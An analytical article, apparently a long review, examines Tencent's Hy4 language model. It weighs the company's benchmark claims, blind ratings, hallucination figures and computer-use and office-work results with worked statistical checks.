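| Social IQa | Questions about everyday social situations | 82.7 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 80.5 |
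| U-MATH | University mathematics problems | 71.6 | 64.8 | 57.4 | 60.9 |
| OCW Courses | Problems from university science courses | 66.7 | 68.2 | 63.3 | 62.6 |

Hy4's base model beat the larger DeepSeek model on 17 of the 18 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics in the full comparison. Six of those leads were half a point or less, too small to mean much. The leads on SuperGPQA, Social IQa and U-MATH are large enough to take seriously. Its programming results were less impressive. On MBPP-plus, a set of short Python exercises, it scored 74.0, below the much smaller Hy3 preview's 77.4.

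These base-model results suggest where the finished model, the one people use, falls short. Hy4's base model matched or beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash's base model on all 18 tests, but the finished DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked above the finished Hy4 on the Vals Index. If both comparisons are sound, Hy4 probably loses its advantage during post-training, which the Hunyuan team has named as the area with the most room for improvement. This is only an inference, because DeepSeek may have continued pre-training between V4 and V4.1, and exam questions measure something different from the Vals Index's practical tasks.

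### The two blind tests

Multiple-choice tests are a poor way to judge the quality of a financial report, so Tencent used blind evaluations, in which people score outputs without knowing which model produced them. It has published two, one for the final version and one for the preview.

The finance test evaluated Hy4 itself. According to Tencent, the Hunyuan team ran it with Tencent Financial Technology, another part of the company. The raters were 213 finance professionals, of whom 153 came from outside institutions and about 70% had more than five years' experience. They judged the models on 579 tasks from real financial work. Hy4 came first with an average score of 3.04. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (version 1017) followed with 2.97, and Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 each got 2.68.

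Tencent ran the engineering test on the preview, so the results don't directly measure Hy4. It had 163 of its own experts rate outputs on 203 engineering tasks. The preview averaged 2.99, Kimi K3 (an earlier model than K3.1 Pro) 2.94 and GLM-5.3 2.92. The News International's *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (2026) gives the maximum as 4.00. Its headline is stronger than Tencent's own description, "slightly ahead".

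Tencent also reported how often the preview won, tied and lost in engineering. With 203 tasks, the percentages convert to whole numbers:

| Opponent | Preview won | Tied | Preview lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95 tasks (46.8%) | 26 (12.8%) | 82 (40.4%) |
| Kimi K3 | 104 tasks (51.2%) | 16 (7.9%) | 83 (40.9%) |

The preview beat Kimi K3 more often than it beat GLM-5.3, but its lead in average score was smaller against Kimi (0.05 versus 0.07). So either its wins over Kimi were narrower or its losses were larger. The averages don't show which, and the difference matters to a user who cares most about avoiding bad failures.

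### How much could be chance

If Tencent repeated the engineering test with 203 new tasks of the same kind, the averages would be slightly different, because some tasks suit one model and some the other. To interpret the lead of 0.07, we need to know whether it is larger than the changes we would expect from the choice of tasks alone.

The win counts allow a simple check that doesn't depend on the scoring scale. If the preview and GLM-5.3 were equally good, each task without a tie would be like a coin toss. In 177 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 95 to 82 happens about 37% of the time. The split against Kimi K3 was 104 to 83, and one at least that uneven would happen about 14% of the time if the models were equally good. Neither result is strong evidence that the preview is better.

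Tencent didn't give win counts for finance in its announcement, so that test needs an estimate from the averages. For each task, take Hy4's score minus the rival's score. If these differences have a standard deviation of s, the average over n tasks has a standard error of

SE = s / √n.

The true lead is usually within about two standard errors of the measured lead. The calculation below assumes that the tasks are independent, that the finance test used the same four-point scale as the engineering test, and that s is one point. Tencent hasn't published s, but one point is a plausible spread on such a scale.

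| Comparison | Tasks | Measured lead | Standard error | Likely range of the true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preview over GLM-5.3, engineering | 203 | 0.07 | 0.070 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
| Preview over Kimi K3, engineering | 203 | 0.05 | 0.070 | −0.09 to 0.19 |
| Hy4 over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, finance | 579 | 0.07 | 0.042 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Hy4 over Kimi K3.1 Pro, finance | 579 | 0.36 | 0.042 | 0.28 to 0.44 |
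| Hy4 over GLM-5.3, finance | 579 | 0.36 | 0.042 | 0.28 to 0.44 |

The first three ranges include zero, so those leads could be due to chance. The lead over DeepSeek is borderline. If s were 0.8 instead of 1, its range would lie just above zero, and a reader who trusts the test may reasonably think Hy4 is slightly ahead.

The lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 does not depend on the guess about s. For 0.36 to be within two standard errors of zero, s would have to be about 4.3 points, but two scores on a scale that ends at 4 can't differ by that much.

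The assumption of independence is more doubtful. Each rater presumably judged several tasks, and a rater's preference for short reports or detailed tables would affect all of those judgements. In a pessimistic case, the test is only as informative as 213 independent judgements, one per rater. The standard error then rises to about 0.07. The lead over DeepSeek is then only one standard error, but the lead over Kimi and GLM is still more than five.

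A firm planning its own trial can use the same arithmetic. If s is one point, it would need about 60 tasks to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true lead of 0.36, and about 1,600 to have the same chance of detecting a lead of 0.07. A small in-house trial can therefore check whether Hy4 is clearly better than Kimi or GLM at the firm's work, but it can't establish whether Hy4 is better than DeepSeek. When the difference is as small as 0.07, price and speed probably matter more.

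### What blind rating can't remove

Even if Hy4's lead is too large to be chance, it could still come from how the test was set up. Tencent says it trained Hy4 on thousands of specialised workspaces and tens of thousands of tasks derived from real financial work in fund research, securities analysis and quantitative investment. It then tested Hy4 on 579 real financial tasks. If both sets came from the same departments, Hy4 would score higher because it had been trained on their formats and habits, even if no task appeared in both. Hy4 would still be the better choice for similar work, but its lead might shrink at a foreign bank that formats its reports differently.

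The engineering test has this problem more severely. Tencent worked with its own engineers and other experts to build the preview's training data around their work, then had its own experts do the rating. Blinding keeps raters from favouring a model because of its name, but they could still prefer output that follows their employer's conventions, and some may have recognised a model they already used at work. Even so, the preview won by only 0.07 and 0.05, so it could easily have lost a test on somebody else's engineering tasks.

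The finance ratings are more persuasive because most of the raters came from outside Tencent. Separate scores for inside and outside raters would show whether the other 60 scored Hy4 higher, and Tencent could publish them without revealing any client's data. It would also help to know whether each rival ran at its highest reasoning setting and with the same tools.

The finance result is somewhat at odds with the Vals Index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both ranked above Hy4. Hy4 may have had special training in finance, or the set of tasks may suit it. An outside finance test of all four models would help to decide between these explanations. Tencent's announcement gave scores only for open models, so readers can't tell from it how far Hy4 is from the best closed model in finance.

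### The benchmarks Tencent left out

During the Reddit session on 21 November, some users pointed out that Tencent had not published results on common benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be difficult even for people with a search engine. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a software project and checks its fix by running the project's tests. According to Yicai Global, the Hunyuan team replied that these benchmarks are old and their scores have saturated, and that it prefers to show results on newer, harder tests.

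A test is saturated when good models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The team is right that GPQA Diamond is saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the Intelligence Index on 4 September, two months before Hy4's launch, and gave saturation as the reason. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's description of its methods, now lists GPQA Diamond as a "legacy" evaluation, together with Terminal-Bench 2.1.

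GPQA Diamond does not clearly separate Hy3 from the preview, which is a much larger model. Artificial Analysis measured Hy3 at 89.7%, while Tencent's page for the preview lists a score of 92.3, apparently from results that a user submitted. The difference is only about five questions out of 198, which is within the range of chance. Harder tests leave more room for measuring progress. Hy3 solved 64.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 0.5% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, so nearly all of the newer test's range is still available.

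In June, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the newer tests the team named. Each task takes an agent roughly an hour on average, whereas a GPQA question needs a single answer. Long tasks are still hard for Tencent's models. A user-submitted result on Tencent's page for the preview shows 15 of 77 tasks solved (19%) on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench 2.0. The team has good reason to prefer tests like these, because they are closer to how people use an agent.

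The reply is less convincing for SWE-bench, which is now a family of tests. The preview's page has entries for two later ones, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. Hy4's results on the same tests would give the simplest comparison between the two versions, and saturation of the original SWE-bench would not justify omitting them.

Tencent also doesn't consistently avoid saturated tests. Its table for the base model includes ARC-Challenge, on which Hy4 and both DeepSeek models scored between 97.0 and 97.3, as well as MMLU and HellaSwag, both older than GPQA. This is defensible because base models can't do agent tasks reliably and developers compare them on the traditional tests. But the table shows that Tencent can easily publish an old score next to the new ones.

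A score on an older test would also help users check that the downloaded weights behave like the hosted model, or that a compressed copy hasn't lost ability. GPQA Diamond suits this well because it has few questions, each with one correct answer. A drop from 92% to 80% would reveal a fault, even though the difference between 92% and 93% is too small to rank two models. Agent tests are harder to repeat because they require the same tools, time limits and surrounding software, and a difference in any of these may change the result. Without an official Hy4 score on a simple test, users first have to run the test on the hosted model to get a reference score.

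So the omission is not evidence that Hy4 did badly, and a buyer would have learned almost nothing about its rank from a GPQA Diamond score. But the omission makes the model harder to check.

### Gains without a baseline

Tencent also said that Hy4 improved on the preview by 19.1% on the GameDev benchmark and by 9.8% on the GameLogic benchmark but, as Dotson noted, it did not release the underlying scores. Professional developers from Tencent's games division had helped with the training, which also covered the Unreal, Unity and Godot game engines.

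Without them, it is unclear how large an improvement 19.1% represents. If it is a relative gain, a preview score of 20 would have become 23.8, and a score of 70 would have become 83.4. If Tencent meant percentage points, a score of 20 would have become 39.1. Tencent wrote "percentage-point" elsewhere in the same announcement when it meant that, so 19.1% is probably a relative gain, which is the smaller improvement for any starting score below 100. A game studio would also need to know how many tasks there were, and whether a person played the results or a program graded the code.

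A third figure has a clearer unit but also lacks a starting score. Hy4 scored 12.03 percentage points higher than the preview on an investment-research benchmark that Rabyte, a financial AI company, ran internally. Rabyte's separateness from Tencent is somewhat reassuring. But an analyst who has to check the output would need to know whether the score rose from 30 to 42, which would mean Hy4 still fails most tasks, or from 80 to 92, which would mean it fails about one in twelve.

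TenureTrail, Tencent's internal test of scientific research, has 123 tasks in seven disciplines. Tencent listed Hy4's strengths as mathematical construction, physical modelling, earth and environmental science, systems engineering and socio-economic decisions, and 智东西 reported that Hy4 came first among the open models. Neither Tencent nor 智东西 gives a score. If each task is passed or failed, and a model passes about half, the margin of error on the total is roughly nine percentage points either way. For a single discipline, with about 18 tasks, it is more than twenty. Hy4's first place could therefore depend on a few tasks, and its strengths in particular fields are even less certain. Tencent could settle much of this by publishing the tasks and the scores of every model it tested.

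## Checking the reported fall in hallucination

*A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (HKU Business School, 2025) defines hallucination as output that sounds reasonable but contradicts the facts or departs from the context. Tencent says Hy4 hallucinates much less than the preview, and it gives starting figures for this claim, which it doesn't do for its claims about game development. In Tencent's internal evaluations, the hallucination rate fell from 12.95% for the preview to 7.2% for Hy4, a relative fall of about 44% (5.75 / 12.95). Errors caused by unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1% to 5.6%, a relative fall of about 76% (17.5 / 23.1).

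An unsupported assumption might be taking "last year" to mean the calendar year when a company's accounts run from July to June. That sounds like a kind of hallucination, but the preview's rate of unsupported assumptions (23.1%) is higher than its hallucination rate (12.95%). Either Tencent doesn't class these assumptions as hallucinations, or the two figures are shares of different totals. Tencent may have used separate sets of questions, or counted assumptions only in tasks whose instructions left something out.

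Tencent made a similar claim in July, when it said Hy3's hallucination rate had fallen from 12.5% in the preview to 5.4% in the final version, according to *腾讯混元Hy3正式发布* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng. If Tencent had used the same test for both models, Hy4, at 7.2%, would hallucinate more than its much smaller predecessor. It seems likelier that the questions got harder. Because the tests may differ, Hy4's 7.2% can be compared only with its own preview's 12.95%, and a company already using Hy3 can't tell from these figures whether Hy4 would make up less.

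### What the percentage is a share of

Suppose a model gets 1,000 questions. It answers 628 correctly, makes up 72 answers and declines to answer the other 300. Its hallucination rate depends on the total we choose:

| Made-up answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 72 / 1,000 | 7.2% |
| Questions it tried to answer | 72 / 700 | 10.3% |
| Questions it did not get right | 72 / 372 | 19.4% |

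Radar Digital describes Tencent's figure as the rate of responses with incorrect or invented information, and notes that nobody independent has validated it. That description fits the first row, or the second if refusals don't count as responses. Tencent doesn't define the rate in its announcement. The difference matters because a model can lower its rate in the first row by refusing more often, without getting any more questions right.

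### Search can lower the rate without adding knowledge

Tencent says it trained Hy4 to search for up-to-date information, combine several sources and check that the facts are consistent. If a user asks about a company's current debt, a model without search has to rely on its training text, which may be a year old. A model that searches well can open the latest filing and check it against a news report. Tencent presumably credits this training for the lower error rates, since it reports them immediately after describing the training, but it doesn't say so outright.

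Search can reduce a model's hallucination rate a lot even if its parameters contain no new knowledge. For example, suppose that without search a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, makes up answers to 130 and declines 70, so its hallucination rate is 13% of all questions. If a search tool finds the answers to half of the 200 questions it couldn't answer, and the model makes up answers to the same share of the other 100, it makes up 65 answers and the rate falls to 6.5%.

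Search can supply many facts that Hy4 lacks. In Tencent's own test, the base model answered only 57.2% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly. A bank that runs Hy4 on a closed network may therefore see a much smaller fall in hallucination than a WorkBuddy user with web search. The training in checking consistency could still help with documents the bank supplies.

Other changes could have contributed to the fall. A Tencent explainer reposted on besthub.dev describes a method in which a classifier checks an earlier Hunyuan model's internal numbers for signs of hallucination and adjusts those numbers. The explainer reports a 30 to 50% reduction in hallucination on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Tencent doesn't mention this method in its account of Hy4's search training.

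### What a reader needs to know about the test

Tencent gives the percentages without the details needed to interpret them:

- Where did the questions come from? Tencent collects complaints from preview users. If it built the test partly from the preview's known mistakes, Hy4 would look better even if it were no better in general, because a model's answers vary and the preview itself might avoid some of those mistakes on a second try.
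- How many questions did each model answer?
- Could both models search, and did they use the same tool? If only Hy4 could search, much of the fall might be due to the tool.
- Who graded the answers, and did they know which model wrote them? A language model used as a grader may also accept inventions that sound plausible.
- Do refusals count in the total? And does one invented detail among twenty correct ones make the whole answer a hallucination?

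The natural places to look for a description of the hallucination test are the model card, the system card and Tencent's research blog. In the preview's card, Tencent doesn't list hallucination among the known faults. ifeng reports that Hy4's system card is mainly about safety and covers evaluation methods, results and known risks, so it may not include a test of office questions. The first thing to check in any description of the test is the number of answers.

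### How many answers it takes

If each model answered n questions, the standard error of the difference between their rates is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n],

where p₁ is 0.1295 and p₂ is 0.072. As with the blind tests, the true fall is usually within about two standard errors of the measured one.

| Answers per model | Made up by the preview | Made up by Hy4 | Standard error | Likely range of the true fall |
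|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 13 | About 7 | 4.2 points | −2.7 to 14.2 points |
| 139 | 18 | 10 | 3.6 points | −1.4 to 12.9 points |
| 500 | About 65 | About 36 | 1.9 points | 2.0 to 9.5 points |
| 1,000 | About 130 | About 72 | 1.3 points | 3.1 to 8.4 points |

Chance could easily explain the fall with 100 answers per model, but it is a poor explanation with 500. The dividing line is about 220 answers per model.

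The row for 139 shows that even a small test can produce a figure with two decimal places, such as 12.95%. Eighteen of 139 answers is 12.95%, and ten of 139 is 7.2%. If the rates are simple proportions of answers, 139 is the smallest total that fits both, and Hy4 could have made up only eight fewer answers than the preview. Tencent may well have used thousands of questions, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

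The fall in assumption errors is less vulnerable to this problem, because a drop from 23.1% to 5.6% would be more than three standard errors even with only 100 answers per model. But nobody outside Tencent knows what counts as an unsupported assumption.

### Why AA-Omniscience gives such different numbers

The best-documented outside test of hallucination is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis (2025) launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 private questions. According to Artificial Analysis, each model answers them once, in its own words and without search or other tools.

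Artificial Analysis counts a hallucination whenever the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, as in the last row of the table of three rates. The separate AA-Omniscience Index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis doesn't penalize refusals, so an index of zero means the model gave as many right answers as wrong ones.

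In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis listed was 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. Later that year, the firm said in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that lower hallucination and better agent skills had brought Google's new model level with GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of the time.

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so even a strong model can have a high rate. The lowest rate of 17% is therefore less alarming than it looks beside Tencent's 7.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest AA-Omniscience Index, 48 points, when Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1. Its right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by 48% of the questions, so it was wrong on at most 26% of them. If it was right on 65% and wrong on 17%, for example, its hallucination rate would be 17 / 35, or 49%.

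No AA-Omniscience rate for Hy4 or the preview can confirm or refute Tencent's figures, partly because of the same arithmetic. Suppose that 7.2% is a share of all questions. If Hy4 got 60% of them right, its rate by Artificial Analysis's definition would be 7.2 / 40, or 18%. If it got 90% right, the rate would be 7.2 / 10, or 72%, even though it made up no more answers. AA-Omniscience also uses different questions, which are deliberately hard, and models must answer them from memory, whereas Tencent's test may have allowed search.

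It would be more useful to compare the preview with Hy4 on AA-Omniscience itself. If Hy4 did much better there, search couldn't be the reason, so the model must recall more facts or more often decline questions it would get wrong. If the two did equally well, the improvement Tencent reports probably depends on search or on the kind of questions it asked. Anyone who can run both sets of weights can try this with a smaller set of questions that Artificial Analysis has published, adjusted to give results consistent with the private ones. These questions are public, though, so later models may have been trained on them.

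### A test on your own documents

For a company that wants answers about its own contracts or reports, the model's general knowledge matters less than whether it answers only from those documents. A useful test needs about 200 questions, 150 of which can be answered from the documents. The other 50 should ask for something that isn't there, such as the late-payment penalty in a contract without one, to check whether the model says it is missing. Questions about names, amounts and dates work well because the answers are quick to check.

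Both models should get the same documents, instructions and settings, with no web search. Tencent recommends a temperature of 0.9 for the preview, which leaves a fair amount of randomness in the choice of each token, so the same question can get a different answer next time. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which answer then marks each one as right, made up or wrongly declined. For questions that need outside information, HKU Business School checks for outdated answers as well as fabricated ones, and a company could repeat that check with search on.

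Here is a worked count with invented results:

| | Preview | Hy4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the documents (150): right | 126 | 132 |
| Answer in the documents: made up | 12 | 7 |
| Answer in the documents: wrongly declined | 12 | 11 |
| No answer in the documents (50): rightly declined | 36 | 43 |
| No answer in the documents: made up | 14 | 7 |
| All made-up answers | 26 of 200 (13%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |

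Because both models answered the same questions, the company can compare them question by question, which usually takes fewer answers to detect a difference. Suppose both models made something up on 8 questions, only the preview did on 18, and only Hy4 did on 6. The 8 shared failures don't show which model is better, so the company can apply the coin-toss check from the blind tests to the other 24. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen only about 2% of the time. That would be good evidence that Hy4 makes things up less often on this kind of question.

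The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The preview made up answers to 8% of the answerable questions and 28% of the unanswerable ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall rate would have been 18% instead of 13%, so it is better to report the two rates separately.

Hy4's own hallucination rate matters more than the improvement when the company decides whether to use the model at all. Hy4 made up 14 of 200 answers, or 7%, but with a test of this size the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 11%. If one invented answer in ten would be too many, the company needs a larger test before anyone relies on Hy4's answers without checking them.

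## Judging whether Hy4 can operate a computer and do office work

A wrong click can immediately send a message or overwrite a file, whereas a made-up answer does harm only when somebody relies on it. Most of the evidence on how well Hy4 operates a computer comes from Tencent's own scores and from reviewers with early access.

### How a model operates a computer

A language model can't move a mouse. It works with a surrounding program, often called a harness, and the two repeat the same cycle:

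1. The harness sends the model the task and a screenshot or the latest output from the command line.
2. The model works out the next step.
3. It writes an action in a fixed format, such as a position to click, some text to type or a command to run.
4. The harness carries out the action and captures the result.
5. The model compares the result with what it expected, and then continues, tries something else or reports that it has finished.

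Most of the results below use WorkBuddy as the harness, so they measure Hy4 and WorkBuddy together. Running the weights with a different harness may give different results.

The cycle uses a lot of tokens because the harness normally resends the whole history at every step. If each step adds 1,500 tokens, a 100-step task sends 1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 7.6 million tokens of input. The KV cache saves most of the repeated computation. Tencent reported in its third-quarter results that WorkBuddy has over ten million daily users, who use more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly ten million each.

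The command line is usually better than the mouse when a task allows it. One command can rename 500 files, it does exactly the same thing each time, and if it fails, it normally returns an error message that the model can read. Doing this with the mouse takes hundreds of clicks, any of which can miss. But many programs have no usable command line, and some results have to be checked visually. A command can confirm that a slide contains a chart, but the model has to see the slide to tell whether the chart covers the title.

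According to DoNews's *腾讯混元 Hy4 正式版发布* (2026), Hy4 can combine both routes flexibly. Tencent trained it specially on Blender and on computer-aided design (CAD) software. *腾讯混元Hy4去同福客栈打工，干得怎么样？* (数智奔流, 2026) reports that the Hunyuan team and Tencent's cloud division built a sandbox, a closed-off environment with several hundred applications, for Hy4 to practice in.

智东西 saw the combination when it asked Hy4 to redesign its website in the style of another site. Hy4 read the HTML of both sites to learn their structure, and took screenshots to judge proportions and colours, which are hard to tell from code.

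### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Reliability per step | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

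Real tasks are more forgiving than this, because an agent can notice a mistake and undo it. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs half of them is effectively in the 99.5% row. If it repairs nine in ten, it is in the 99.9% row, and its success on the long task rises from 37% to 90%. For long tasks, the check at the end of each cycle can therefore matter as much as the action. The check can't help with steps that can't be undone, such as sending a message.

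Hy4 seems to be relatively weak at checking its work by eye. 智东西 gave it a flat picture of Tencent's penguin mascot and asked for a 3D model in Blender with room for a screen in the belly. After 17 minutes, Hy4 delivered a first version that got the scarf and belly right and added openings for a USB-C port, a speaker and a microphone, which the reviewer hadn't asked for. Six rounds of corrections then took the reviewer more than 30 minutes. The left eye in the picture is an upright white oval, but Hy4 kept drawing it as a black arc floating on the face. It got the eye right only after enlarging the picture fourfold and then eightfold.

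The reviewer found Hy4 good at checking the 3D model's geometry, where it can read measurements back from Blender as numbers, but weaker at comparing the result with the picture. Still, every round improved the 3D model. The job used about 500,000 tokens of context, and Hy4 kept to the original request throughout.

### Public computer-use tests

The standard public test is OSWorld, in which an agent must complete tasks on a real desktop. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presents the revised version, on which developers now report their results. It has 369 tasks involving browsers, files and office programs, and human experts complete 72.4% of them, according to gentic.news, a website that tracks AI agents.

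Neither Tencent's launch announcement nor the press reports on it include a Hy4 score on OSWorld-Verified or any other public test of operating a graphical interface. The long benchmark table in Tencent's research blog is the place to look for one. The scores below show what Hy4 would have to match.

| System | OSWorld-Verified | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Official results, August 2026 |
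| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Official results, August 2026 |
| Human experts | 72.4% | gentic.news |
| UI-Mate-9B, a small Tencent model | 66.2% | The model's own card |

The first two scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the test team's official results. Claude Fable 5 worked from the screen alone in a single run, with at most 100 steps per task. If the average task took 30 steps, Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% would correspond to about 99.5% reliability per step and UI-Mate-9B's 66.2% to about 98.6%, so a difference of less than one percentage point per step would produce the gap of about 20 points between their scores.

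UI-Mate-9B is a separate model, so its score can't substitute for Hy4's, but it shows that Tencent can run the test and is willing to publish the result. The card *UI-Mate-9B* also lists 61.7 on WindowsAgentArena, a similar test for Windows, and only 34.0 on OSWorkerBench, which counts strict successes.

In independent testing by Vals AI, Hy4 completed 39 of 99 command-line tasks. The tasks are hard, but the score is a reason not to leave Hy4 unsupervised on a long technical job.

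### Three WorkBuddy scores that look inconsistent

Tencent bases its claim that Hy4 can do office work mainly on two internal evaluations. In the first, built around WorkBuddy, Tencent reported an average score of 83.18 and a pass rate of 96.15%. Hy4 ranked first in nine of twelve scenarios "within the mainland Chinese market", a comparison that excludes the leading American models. Tencent's announcement doesn't identify the three scenarios where Hy4 didn't rank first or give any rival's score.

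The second evaluation is WorkIndex, which Tencent built from typical WorkBuddy jobs. These include changing a few pages of an existing slide deck, repairing a table and processing a video clip (字母榜, 2026, *姚顺雨拒绝想太久*). Hy4 scored 51.4 and Hy4 flash 42.1.

A reader could conclude from the first evaluation that Hy4 almost always succeeds at office work, and from the second that it succeeds half the time. The tasks in WorkIndex may simply be harder. But different definitions of success could produce the same gap even if the tasks were identical. Here are some invented results for 100 tasks:

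| Tasks | Quality of the output | Score for each |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Flawless | 100 |
| 45 | Usable after corrections | 70 |
| 4 | Unusable | 17 |

The average score is 83.18. With a pass mark of 60, the pass rate is 96%. If only flawless work counts, the success rate is 51%. All three numbers describe the same model and are close to Tencent's. Tencent hasn't said how it calculates WorkIndex, so this shows only that its figures can be consistent with one another.

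A "pass" could mean that WorkBuddy produced a file that opens, that a grader gave the file at least 60 points, or that an employee could send it to a client unchanged. Only the third kind of pass would save the employee from having to correct the file, and a 96.15% pass rate by that standard is hard to believe when the average score is 83.

The number of tasks is also unknown, but if each task counts once, every total up to 440 that can produce a score that rounds to 96.15% is a multiple of 26. The smallest possible total is 26 tasks with one failure, in which case the true failure rate could be almost 20%. If each of the twelve scenarios had the same number of tasks, the smallest total is 156, or 13 per scenario, with six failures. The true failure rate would then probably be between 1% and 8%. But 13 tasks are too few to rank two similar models within a scenario, so some of the nine first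 places could be due to luck.

WorkIndex is the more useful of the two for following Tencent's progress, because a model that already passes 96% of the other test has little room to improve on it. IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026) reports that a WorkIndex task costs a thirteenth as much with Hy4 flash as with Hy4 preview, and a twentieth as much as with Hy4. Hy4 therefore costs about one and a half times as much per task as the preview. Both have the same standard API prices, so Hy4 probably uses more tokens, although IT168 also writes that Hy4's costs have improved.

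Tencent also had people judge the smaller model, Hy4 flash. According to 字母榜, 85 Tencent employees who use WorkBuddy rated the results of 259 tasks on a four-point scale. Hy4 flash averaged 2.79 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 2.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A buyer would learn more from the same kind of test of Hy4, with outside raters, than from the pass rate.

### What outside rankings and user numbers add

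Two outside rankings give mixed support. In its results, Tencent cites Agent Arena, where Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on 6 November. That leaderboard's measures include task success and user satisfaction. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Hy4 scored 35 points, according to 数智奔流. That is 11 below Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Vals Index put the two models closer together, which suggests that it happens to suit Hy4. Separate scores on the Intelligence Index's two office tests, AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, would be more relevant to a WorkBuddy user than the total.

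WorkBuddy's popularity is weak evidence about Hy4, because the product also runs other companies' models. In *小微日活3000万*, 卫夕指北 (2026) quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, calling WorkBuddy the biggest customer of almost every open-weight model in China. Some of its ten million daily users may never have used Hy4.

### One office task from start to finish

智东西 also tested Hy4 on a task many analysts would recognise. It reports one attempt, so the result is an example of Hy4's performance rather than a measurement of it.

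The reviewer asked Hy4 for a slide deck on SpaceX's third-quarter results. The deck had to make full use of the material on the company's investor-relations site, including the earnings update, the questions and answers, the transcript and the 10-Q (the quarterly report that American listed companies file with the regulator).

Hy4 found the site and began downloading. The PDF of the earnings update downloaded extremely slowly, so Hy4 took the same text from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website and kept the PDF only for reference. The questions and answers were blocked in the reviewer's region, so Hy4 searched for other information to fill the gap and disclosed the limitation in its reply.

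The first deck took about 30 minutes. The reviewer compared several figures with the originals and found them all correct, but every slide was a dense block of text. After the reviewer complained, Hy4 added pictures from SpaceX's report to the slides. The reviewer thought the second version was attractive and informative.

This is a good result, mainly because Hy4 reported what it couldn't get. It is somewhat surprising, since Hy4 made up answers to 89% of the questions it didn't get right on AA-Omniscience, according to 数智奔流. But Hy4 can report a blocked download because the failure is obvious, while a false memory gives no sign that it is wrong.

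A person would still have had several things to do before presenting the deck:

- **Check the figures.** If one figure in ten were wrong, a check of five would find no error 59% of the time. It takes 29 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.
- **Replace the missing source.** Information from a search may not match what the managers said in the blocked document.
- **Judge the selection.** Every number can be right in a deck that leaves out the quarter's worst news.
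- **Fix the presentation.** Hy4 didn't recognise by itself that the first version was unpleasant to read.

The time Hy4 saves is the time the analyst would have needed alone, minus the time spent checking Hy4's work. If making the deck alone takes four hours and checking Hy4's version carefully takes one, Hy4 saves three hours.

### WeChat

Tencent has two quite different ways of automating tasks in WeChat, and only one of them uses Hy4.

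The first is ordinary computer use, in which Hy4 operates the desktop version of WeChat from outside, as it would any other program. When 智东西 had it post a comment, it clicked accurately and completed the whole process, but so slowly that the reviewer sped up the recording twentyfold. It also took over the mouse, so the reviewer couldn't use the computer without risking an interruption. Summarising a work group's messages went better. Hy4 opened WeChat, found the group, scrolled through it and returned a fairly complete summary in about two minutes, including edits that a colleague had marked on an image.

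The second is Xiaowei, an assistant built into WeChat. Tencent confirmed in June that it was testing Xiaowei, according to The Straits Times' *Can WeChat become China’s killer AI app?* (2026). Stanciuc's *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (2026) gave the third quarter as the target for a full public launch. Tencent missed that target, and its third-quarter results, published on 18 November, still described a limited test, though the company had widened it and tied it more closely to shopping. The test is small only by WeChat's standards. Xiaowei had 30 million daily users, the first figure Tencent has given, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026).

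Xiaowei apparently doesn't run on Hy4, so its user numbers are no evidence of Hy4's quality. 钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天* reports that Xiaowei uses WeLM, a model from the WeChat team, and passes some complex questions to DeepSeek. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so its account needs confirmation, but IT168's list of products that use Hy4 doesn't include Xiaowei either.

Xiaowei carries out tasks through mini-programs, the small apps that companies run inside WeChat. Tencent opened the system to developers on 8 June, and China Economic Review's *WeChat to integrate AI agent for food delivery, ride hailing apps* (2026) lists the delivery company Meituan, the ride-hailing company Didi and the travel sites Trip.com and Tongcheng among the first testers.

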